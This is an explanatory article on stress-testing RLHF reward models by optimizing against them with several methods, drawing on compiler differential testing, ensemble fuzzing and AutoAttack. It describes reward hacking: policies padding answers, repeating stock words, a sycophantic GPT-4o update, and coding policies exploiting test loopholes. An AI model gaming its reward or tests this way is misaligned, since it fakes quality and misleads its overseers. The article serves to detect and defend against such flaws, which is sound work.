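# Stress-testing reward models with many different optimizers

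## Reward models and how optimization exposes their flaws

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers train it on records of human preferences, then use its scores to train a language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, developers now mostly use the result of that check as the reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that reward models remain valuable for counselling, fiction and other open-ended work because they can learn qualities that are hard to write down.

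A reward model's score is only an estimate, and for some kinds of response it is far too high. An optimizer that searches hard for high scores tends to produce those responses. In stress-testing, testers deliberately optimize against a reward model as hard as they can before anyone relies on it, then inspect the results. Running several optimizers that work in different ways might strengthen the test, much as software engineers feed the same input to several programs and look for disagreement.

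### From pairs of responses to a score

The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset with the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, but that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The dataset marks the Ramaphosa answer as preferred, and the reward model receives that label without a reason for it. The preferred answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the pair doesn't show which of these qualities led to the preference.

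To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. The probability of the choice is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.82 that a person picks Ramaphosa. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the person made. In this example the person picked Ramaphosa, so the loss is about 0.20. Had the person picked Zuma, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the Zuma score up and the Ramaphosa score down. The textbook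 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training over a whole dataset as logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the most common way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and attach a final layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response.

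A reward model is a kind of learned specification. In ordinary software, somebody writes down what a program should do, and a reader can check the text for gaps. In RLHF, the reward model serves as the specification, since training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highly. But nobody wrote it and nobody can read it through, so one has to try responses on it and look at the scores to learn what it rewards. A written scoring guide has a different weakness, as Baldo and colleagues point out, because it rewards only what its writers thought to include.

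### From a score to a changed policy

The policy is the system that produces the responses. It can be a language model alone or one combined with a rule for selecting among its outputs. An optimizer is any procedure that changes which responses the policy produces in order to raise the reward model's score. In standard RLHF, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

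Without some restraint this often ends badly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that unrestrained language models often drift into nonsensical text. Developers therefore measure how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, the model as it was before any optimization, and charge for the distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π it is, on a prompt x,

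$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy used to open 1% of its replies with "Okay" and now opens 60% that way, this change alone makes the divergence at least 2.1 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

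The training objective then becomes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence, where a larger τ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead maximize the average score while limiting the divergence to at most K.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting its score or quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. They advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have applied. This is a problem for tests with several optimizers, because methods given the same KL budget may not optimize equally hard against the reward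 model.

### Three sources of error

True quality is how good a response is by the standard the developers intended. People can estimate it but not observe it directly. A flaw is a kind of response that the reward model scores too high relative to its true quality, and an exploit is a behaviour that raises an optimizer's score by taking advantage of a flaw. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, any of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. Errors can arise in people's judgments, in the reward model's fit to those judgments, and in its extrapolation beyond them.

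Human evaluators can misjudge whether a model did what its developers intended. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which evaluators watched two-dimensional renderings of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. In a text task, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Even a reward model that reproduced such judgments perfectly would reproduce these mistakes.

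A reward model can also misfit the judgments it is trained on. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, following Schulman, distinguishes approximation error, where the model cannot represent the preferences, from estimation error, where it fits chance patterns in its sample. Some approximation error is unavoidable when people disagree, because a single score per response cannot match people who want different things. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects.

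Pairwise labels also discard the strength of a preference. Casper and colleagues imagine two kinds of answer, one steady and one subtle. Evaluators always value the steady kind at 1. They value the subtle kind at 10 when they see its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The subtle answers have an average value of 4, compared with 1 for the steady ones, but they lose 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those comparisons would score them about 0.4 lower.

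Extrapolation is another source of error. Many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, and Casper and colleagues note that this can hold even with unlimited data. These rules may agree on responses like those in the training set but disagree on unfamiliar ones, which is where optimization leads. Liu and colleagues observe that an optimized policy may produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so the relevant error is the error on the responses that optimization selects. A reward model that scores 999 of 1,000 responses correctly but greatly overrates the last has a small average error, yet picking the highest-scoring response will probably select the bad one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that where preference data is sparse, superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score.

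Length bias is a common example, and several of these errors contribute to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces the bias to spurious correlations in the training data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 responses under a standard reward model. Singhal and Xu's *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model.

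Some of the reward for length reflects a real preference. Lambert notes that average users like longer, more complete answers. A reward model is flawed when it keeps raising the score for extra words that no longer help.

### Overoptimization

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus 0.01 for every word. Two hundred words of filler add 2 points. If the filler lowers true quality by 1, the score still rises by 1, so an optimizer that maximizes the score will pad its answers. From these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of people would choose the padded answer over the original.

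Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score rises while its true quality falls. Let S(K) and Q(K) be the average score and average true quality of a policy optimized within a KL budget K. Both usually rise at first, which is why RLHF works. Overoptimization begins at a budget K* beyond which S(K) keeps rising but Q(K) falls.

K* depends partly on the data used to train the reward model. Aouad and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which true quality follows a bell curve, and conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, doubling the preference data raises the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

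Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that in overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning a high score on both old and new prompts, but the score becomes a worse measure of the goal. A high score on new prompts therefore doesn't show that the policy is meeting the goal.

In a recent example, Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for 200 steps against a reward model for short stories and estimated true quality with an outside writing benchmark. The reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel run on clinical counselling, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

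An opening "Okay" is harmless in one reply but a fault when most replies have it, so a tester who reads responses one at a time could pass every one and miss the exploit.

The problem has also affected a publicly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly with a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users said, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks had looked good and trial users had preferred the new version, but expert testers had said it "felt off".

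### Several optimizers against one reward model

Developers already test reward models incidentally by optimizing against them. Casper and colleagues explain that, because true quality is unknown, developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and judging the policy's outputs. The result depends on the algorithm, the computing power and many smaller settings, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how robust the result is to those choices. A reward model might look sound only because the optimizer was weak or never explored outputs that would expose the flaw.

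The proposal is to vary the optimizer on purpose. Testers would run several unlike optimizers against the same reward model, estimate the true quality of what each one produces, and compare the exploits. Four kinds are the obvious candidates:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy's weights in small steps toward higher-scoring responses.
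- Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Direct preference methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on preferred and rejected pairs without querying a reward model during training.
- Token search looks directly for text that raises the score, often with the help of gradients.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups optimization methods by whether they change the language model's weights, as PPO and DPO do, or leave them fixed, as best-of-n does. Direct preference methods such as DPO are the least natural fit for stress-testing a reward model, because the reward model would have to choose the winner in each training pair. They should still be included, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they also overoptimize.

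A fair test of whether different optimizers expose more flaws compares them with a single optimizer given the same total effort, since four runs of any optimizer will find more flaws than one run. Optimizers that work differently may find different exploits. But all four would be maximizing the same score, probably from the same starting policy, and could easily converge on the same padded answers.

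If testers find nothing wrong with the output of four optimizers, the reward model may be sound, or all four optimizers may have missed the same flaw. The testers may also have missed a flaw that the output does show. Casper and colleagues warn that evaluation and training both rely on human approval, so their failures will be correlated. Software engineers met a similar difficulty with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the programs vote on the output. In experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

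No published experiment seems to have run all four kinds of optimizer against the same reward model with the same measure of true quality, so any answer has to draw on partial comparisons, experience from software testing, and probability theory.

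## Differential testing and searching one target with many methods

In differential testing, software testers give the same input to several programs that should agree, and treat a difference in the output as a sign of a bug. In ensemble fuzzing, they run several bug-finding tools on a single program. Running several optimizers against one reward model is more like ensemble fuzzing than differential testing, and this affects what testers can conclude from the results.

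### How differential testing works

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described a method for testing C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program in a language such as C into instructions a machine can run. Generating millions of test programs is easy, but testers also need an oracle, which is some way to decide what each program should print. Working out the right output of a randomly generated program by hand means following every step the computer would take. Differential testing avoids most of that work by running the same program through several compilers and examining only the cases where the results differ.

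The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a test program. Random characters rarely get past a compiler's first checks, so McKeeman's team defined seven levels of test quality, from strings of characters up to complete programs that print their own results.
2. Send the program to several machines, each with a different compiler, and run it.
3. Compare the results. The system files crashes, endless loops and differing outputs separately, and throws away tests on which all the compilers agree.
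4. Shorten each remaining test. The system tries 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and keeps a change if the failure still occurs. This often takes more than 10,000 compilations and cuts a program of 500 to 600 lines down to a few.
5. Have a person examine the short version, discard duplicates and report the real bugs.

Some differences are false alarms. The C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. McKeeman's team reran the suspicious programs with extra checks around their arithmetic and discarded any that broke a rule of the language. They also printed only a few digits of each decimal number so that rounding differences didn't count.

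The method found new bugs every day at DIGITAL, most of them in the rival compilers used for comparison. One compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, and another rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`. McKeeman also noticed that random tests keep finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. Testers of a reward model can expect the same problem. If padding an answer easily raises the score, the optimizers will keep returning padded answers, and the testers may have to correct for length before they can find other flaws.

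### Csmith and the wrong majority

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) made differential testing much more powerful by introducing Csmith, a generator of random C programs. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program without a definite meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Csmith generates complicated programs that avoid undefined behaviour and whose results don't depend on the compiler's choices. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables, and it should print the same checksum whichever correct compiler is used for a given type of machine. With three or more compilers, testers can suspect whichever one produces a checksum in the minority.

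Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of their 79 as serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

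The Csmith researchers preferred to work with compiler developers who fixed bugs quickly, because common bugs can hide ones that appear once in a million tests. Standard coverage measures gave little guidance about the remaining bugs. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's existing tests increased the share of GCC's lines of code that the tests ran by less than half a percentage point, even though Csmith was finding bugs those tests had missed.

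Voting works only if the majority is right. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong output, or two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on one program. They examined the failing programs by hand, so they would have noticed a wrong majority as long as one compiler disagreed with it. They would have missed an error that every compiler shared, which they describe as an inherent limitation of testing without an oracle. Their results suggest that unanimous errors are unlikely for the kinds of programs Csmith generates, but can't rule them out.

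This is a much better result than experiments with N-version programming would suggest, where separately written programs often failed together. Yang and colleagues think this is because most of the bugs they found were in the parts of a compiler that rearrange its internal version of a program, and these internal versions differ greatly between compilers. In a blog post, Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, guesses that the programs in the N-version experiments had more of their complexity close to the specification, where programmers are more likely to make similar mistakes. Regehr adds that compilers may well share mistakes in tricky and rarely used parts of C, such as the rounding modes for decimal numbers, which the group did not test.

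A reader of that post asked whether the method would miss a bug that all compilers shared. Regehr agreed that it could, but said that if all compilers agree on some behaviour, it is probably correct and the standard should change to match. This had already happened with the remainder from dividing the smallest possible integer by −1. Regehr read the 1999 standard as defining the result, but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the next standard made it undefined. A reward model's errors can't be resolved this way, because people won't start to prefer padded answers if every optimizer finds that they score best.

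### What varies and what stays the same

Differential testing runs the same input through several programs, any of which may be faulty. A test with several optimizers keeps the reward model under test fixed and varies the methods used to search it. Two correct compilers must lead to the same output, but two working optimizers can find different responses. Given a prompt for a short story, PPO and best-of-n might return two different stories that are both good and both score well. A difference between optimizers is therefore not a sign of a flaw. Agreement does not show that the reward model is sound either, because all the optimizers may have raised the score with the same padding.

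Testers should pool what the optimizers find and count every confirmed exploit. If one optimizer out of four finds a response with a high score and low true quality, it has exposed a flaw in the reward model, whatever the other three found. Voting therefore makes no sense here, although it does for compilers, where one that disagrees with four others is probably the one with the bug.

The optimizers all maximize the same score, so the highest score any of them reaches is a benchmark for the others. If token search finds a response that scores 9 and best-of-n reaches only 6 on the same prompt, best-of-n has missed at least one high-scoring response, and its failure to expose a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. The comparison is only fair if both methods had the same limits, which is hard to arrange because equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization.

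Comparing optimizers also can't replace the oracle. A compiler tester can tell that something is wrong when two checksums differ, but a reward model tester has to estimate the true quality of each response in some other way. A mistake in that estimate can hide a real flaw or suggest one that doesn't exist. The table lists the possible outcomes.

| Optimizers that reach a high score with low true quality | Reward model | Optimizers | Oracle |
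|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Probably has a flaw that is easy to reach | Strong enough to find this flaw, though they may all miss others | Worth checking on a sample, since an oracle that is too harsh would give the same result |
| Some of them | Has a flaw if even one case holds up | The others were too weak, could not reach the flaw, or settled on other responses | Must apply the same standard to every optimizer's responses |
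| None, although scores rose a lot | May be sound for the kinds of response that the optimizers reached | May all have missed the same flaw | May share the reward model's error, for example by also favouring length |
| None, and scores hardly rose | Remains largely untested | Probably failed, or had too small a budget | Had few high-scoring responses to judge |

Comparing several reward models on one optimizer's responses would match differential testing more closely. Yang and colleagues compile one program with three compilers and separate the majority from the minority. Testers could likewise score one optimizer's responses with three reward models. The reward models would then be the programs under test, and disagreement between them could be evidence of an error.

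However, reward models are harder to compare than compilers. Since a single score means nothing by itself, testers would have to compare how the models rank pairs of responses. Two models trained on different people's judgments may rank a pair differently without either being wrong, much as programs built by two compilers may behave differently where the C standard allows it. And if every model learned to reward length from similar data, they would all score the padded answer highly and testers would see no disagreement. This design would also test only the kinds of response that the one optimizer produced, a weakness that using several optimizers is meant to fix.

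### Several fuzzers on one program

Fuzzers are tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and detect crashes and other anomalies. In fuzzing, as in a test with several optimizers, the target stays fixed and the search method can vary. Unlike reward model testing, fuzzing has a quick and reliable oracle for one important class of bug, because a crash, as McKeeman remarked, is never the right answer.

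*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2018) tested whether a mix of different fuzzers does better than copies of one. AFL and its variants AFLFast and FairFuzz make small changes to existing inputs and keep the versions that reach new parts of the program. libFuzzer works similarly but tracks progress through the program differently. Radamsa generates variations of sample files without using any information about the program, and QSYM adds a solver that finds inputs that satisfy difficult conditions in the code.

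EnFuzz runs several of these fuzzers at once. Every two minutes it collects the inputs that caused a new crash or reached new code and passes them to the other fuzzers. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a small program that crashes only if one input is "Magic Str" and the other is "Magic Num". One fuzzer is good at guessing the first phrase and another the second. Neither can cause the crash alone, and combining their results at the end doesn't help. But if the second fuzzer receives an input from the first that already contains "Magic Str", it only has to add "Magic Num".

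In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used 24 real programs from a Google benchmark. Each fuzzer or team ran ten times, for 24 hours each time, on four processor cores. A single type of fuzzer, run as four cooperating copies or, for QSYM, alongside AFL, found between 25 and 37 bugs on average. The table shows how the teams did on the same hardware.

| Fuzzers | Seeds shared | Average bugs found |
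|---|---|---|
| AFL only | Yes | 34 |
| libFuzzer only | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz | No | 12 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, QSYM | Yes | 41 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

Computing power is the same in every row, so this is the kind of comparison that a test with several optimizers needs. The most varied team found 60 bugs, compared with 37 for the best single fuzzer. A team of three closely related fuzzers did no better than libFuzzer alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that more diversity brings better results.

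The experiment can't fully separate the effect of diversity from the quality of each team's members, because every team had different members. In six of the programs, libFuzzer found 11 bugs in total where AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz found none, so any team was likely to gain from including it. But libFuzzer did worse than AFL on one version of the encryption library OpenSSL, where it found one bug and AFL found five.

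Sharing mattered about as much as variety. The three related fuzzers found only 12 bugs when they ran separately, far fewer than four cooperating copies of AFL. Running PPO, best-of-n and token search separately and combining the results at the end is like running those three fuzzers separately. A tester could instead share findings between optimizers, for example by starting token search from the highest-scoring best-of-n responses. But then the optimizers' results would no longer be independent evidence. If token search started from a padded answer and ended with one, its result would add little to what best-of-n had already shown.

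Chen and colleagues also tried to measure diversity. For each program, they calculated how many more or fewer paths through the code a fuzzer covered than AFL did, as a fraction of AFL's total, and took the variance of that fraction across programs. AFLFast scored 0.04 and libFuzzer 11.9. This measures how much a fuzzer's advantage over AFL varies between programs, which is not quite the same as how different its discoveries are. A fuzzer that covered as many paths as AFL in every program would score zero, even if it covered entirely different ones. They also suggest a better measure, which is counting what only one fuzzer finds. For optimizers, that would mean counting the flaws that only one of them exposes.

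### The rising cost of each further bug

A simpler alternative to a mixed team is to run one method for longer. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much this achieves, using more than four CPU-years of runs by AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. They estimated the effect of more machines by dividing the times in their existing records by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as though the fuzzer had generated the same inputs faster. This ignores the overhead of coordinating many machines, so it underestimates the resources needed.

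Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. On a benchmark of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, this rule explained at least 97% of the variation in the average number of additional bugs found. Böhme and Falk imagine Google running 25,000 machines for a month without finding anything new, then using 100 times as many and finding five critical bugs. Once Google had fixed those five, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most about five more.

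They explain the pattern with a model in which a fuzzer draws inputs at random. If a single input exposes bug i with probability p_i, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

The same formula can describe a search for flaws in a reward model. Suppose there are five flaws, and a randomly drawn response exposes them with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A hundred responses expose about 1.7 of the flaws on average, a thousand expose 2.7, and ten thousand expose 3.7. Each additional flaw takes ten times as many responses as the one before. Best-of-n fits this model fairly well because it draws every response from the same policy. PPO changes the policy as it goes and may make a rare kind of response common, so it fits less well.

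Böhme and Falk's rule covers running more of the same fuzzer, not adding a different one. The formula shows when a different one would help. Suppose each attempt by optimizer A has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the first of two flaws and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exposing the second, and these chances are reversed for optimizer B. A thousand attempts by A expose about one flaw on average, but 500 attempts by each expose about two. If A and B had the same chances for each flaw, dividing the attempts between them would gain nothing. The gain comes from flaws that are rare for one optimizer and common for the other. A flaw that is rare for both still takes many attempts to expose.

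### AutoAttack

Researchers have already run a test of this kind on image classifiers, programs that decide what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Many papers propose defences against these images and report the classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. By 2020 other researchers had broken many of these defences with stronger attacks, showing that robust accuracy had often been high only because the first attack was weak.

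The usual attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image step by step to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that relying on PGD alone was one reason for the poor evaluations. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that maximize different measures of error. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

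Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published classifiers that involve no randomness. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack that required much more computation.

Individual attacks sometimes failed completely. Against one defence, the version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy (the usual measure of error in training) left robust accuracy at 89.5%, while FAB and the other version of PGD both reduced it to zero. Against another defence, FAB had no effect and left accuracy at 79.3%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. In each case, the classifier would have looked robust to someone who had run only the failed attack.

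Croce and Hein trace some of the failures to a gradient that disappears. Write p_y for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, p_i for the probability of each other label, and z for the raw outputs behind these probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image x is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

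When the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms are close to 0. The computer rounds them to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing the classifier's decisions. The second version of PGD avoids this by using a measure of error that doesn't change when the outputs are rescaled.

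Combining the attacks added little beyond the strongest single attack. Across the 49 classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks combined was never more than about 2.2 points below accuracy under the strongest one, and for most classifiers the gap was within half a point. The main benefit of using four attacks was that at least one worked well on every classifier, since nobody knew in advance which would fail on which. If optimizers behave similarly against reward models, running several may protect testers from trusting one that happens to fail, even if the successful ones mostly expose the same flaws.

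Testing an image classifier with AutoAttack is also easier than testing a reward model. AutoAttack makes only tiny changes to the image, so testers can assume that the correct label stays the same, and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. An optimizer run against a reward model can replace the whole response, so the response's true quality may change.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

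*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) credits AutoAttack with establishing the de facto standard for testing new defences. Croce and Hein had recommended it as a minimum test and did not present it as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defences, reflects this by listing AutoAttack's result for each defence beside the best known figure for its robust accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

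Adding more attacks of a similar kind doesn't seem to help much. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that using a larger version of AutoAttack, with extra variants of its attacks, on one model raised attack success by 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation. A tester might take such a small gain as a sign that there was little left to find.

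A different defence shows how wrong that conclusion can be. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a classifier that adds random noise to several versions of an image and combines the judgments of many of its internal layers. Under AutoAttack, it kept a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 47.9% on the harder CIFAR-100. Attacks designed for this defence reduced these figures to about 11% and 14%. The paper, whose co-authors include Croce and Hein, states that running AutoAttack is not sufficient.

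The successful attack used only known techniques. The defence combined its internal judgments with an unusual rule that hid the useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced that rule with a simple average, attacked the altered classifier, and used the resulting images on the original. On CIFAR-10 this reduced robust accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging each gradient over many random versions of the image brought it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different measure of error brought it to 11.3%. Features of this defence had held back all four of AutoAttack's methods, which their designers had not adapted to those features.

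This suggests that testers of reward models should reserve some effort for attacks based on what they know about the specific model. For example, if they know that the preference data contained few long technical answers, they could start a search from such answers. A standard set of optimizers would still make results comparable between reward models, but developers who know the set in advance may end up with reward models that resist those optimizers and few others.

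Zhang and colleagues also show how to test whether an attack is strong enough to trust. Using a method devised by earlier researchers, they retrained the classifier's last layer so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near every image, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so the original evaluation had used an attack that often missed existing adversarial examples.

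Reward model testers could similarly plant a flaw in a copy of the reward model, such as three extra points for any response that mentions a particular city. If an optimizer misses the planted flaw, its failure to find flaws in the original is weak evidence that there are none. Finding the planted flaw is still only a limited test of the optimizer, since natural flaws may be harder to find.

The size of the search budget also matters. *Adversarial Frontiers* criticizes evaluations that allow only one fixed amount of change to the image, and cites earlier work showing that they can make a failed attack look like robustness. Reward model evaluations could similarly test each optimizer at several budgets and plot score and estimated true quality at each. A single budget could be too small for overoptimization to begin, or so large that every optimizer produces obvious nonsense and the subtler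 exploits are missed.

Attacks can contain bugs too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported incorrect results because their program allowed changes up to ten times larger than the defence was meant to withstand. The designer of the defence found the mistake. In the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check each one against the original classifier and the permitted limit. People testing a reward model could likewise save every response that an optimizer reports as an exploit and use a separate program to rescore it with the original reward model before anyone judges its quality.

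## What each optimizer can reach

An optimizer can expose a flaw only if it produces a response that has the flaw. That depends on where its responses come from and what information it gets from the reward model. The table covers the four candidate optimizers and prompt optimization, which changes a model's instructions but not its weights.

| Optimizer | What it needs from the reward model | Where its responses come from |
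|---|---|---|
| PPO and its relatives | Scores throughout training | The policy, as training changes it |
| Best-of-n | Scores for n responses to each prompt | The unchanged starting policy |
| Offline DPO | Labels on pairs, before training begins | A fixed set of pairs, then the trained policy |
| Token search | Scores, and usually gradients | Any sequence of tokens |
| Prompt optimization | Scores | The starting policy under new instructions |

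### PPO and its relatives

In each round of training, PPO works out every answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular relative, does without that network and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If the scores in a group are R₁ to R_G, the advantage of answer i is

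$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 7 have advantages of about −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and 1.71. The update makes the last answer more probable and the others less so. To keep each update small, both methods maximize a clipped objective. Write ρ for how many times more probable a token (a word or piece of a word) has become since the policy produced the batch. Each token then contributes

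$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain in that round.

PPO needs the reward model's scores but not its gradients, so a tester can run it against a model whose interface returns only scores.

PPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it by chance. Suppose each round uses 64 prompts with eight answers each, and one answer in 1,000 contains a certain exploit. The exploit then has a 40% chance of appearing in a given round and a 99% chance of appearing within the first ten, even if training hasn't yet made it more common. PPO can also reach extreme behaviour in stages. A starting policy may never write a 2,000-word answer to a simple question, but if 300 words score better than 200, and 400 better than 300, training can gradually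 lead it to that length. PPO is unlikely to find a flaw when partial progress doesn't raise the score, such as a bonus given only for one exact sentence.

The length of the run matters too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several biases in training that scores answers against written criteria. Exploitation began at step 68 for one bias and at step 478 for the slowest, so a tester who stopped at step 400 would have missed the slowest one. Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the biased feature often accompanied real success at the task. How far the policy then exploited a bias depended on how well it could produce the required pattern.

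Chance also plays a large part in what an optimizer finds. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks whose automatic tests contained loopholes, and measured the first step at which at least half of the answers cheated. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point, and identical settings gave different results from run to run. When the median of five runs was used to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the average error was 24%. Runs reached the point sooner when they generated more answers per prompt or ordered the prompts from easy to hard. The rewards came from tests, not a learned reward model, but training against a reward model involves the same random sampling that caused the variation. One PPO run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no flaws,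 and a tester who wants to find flaws quickly might copy the settings that led to earlier cheating.

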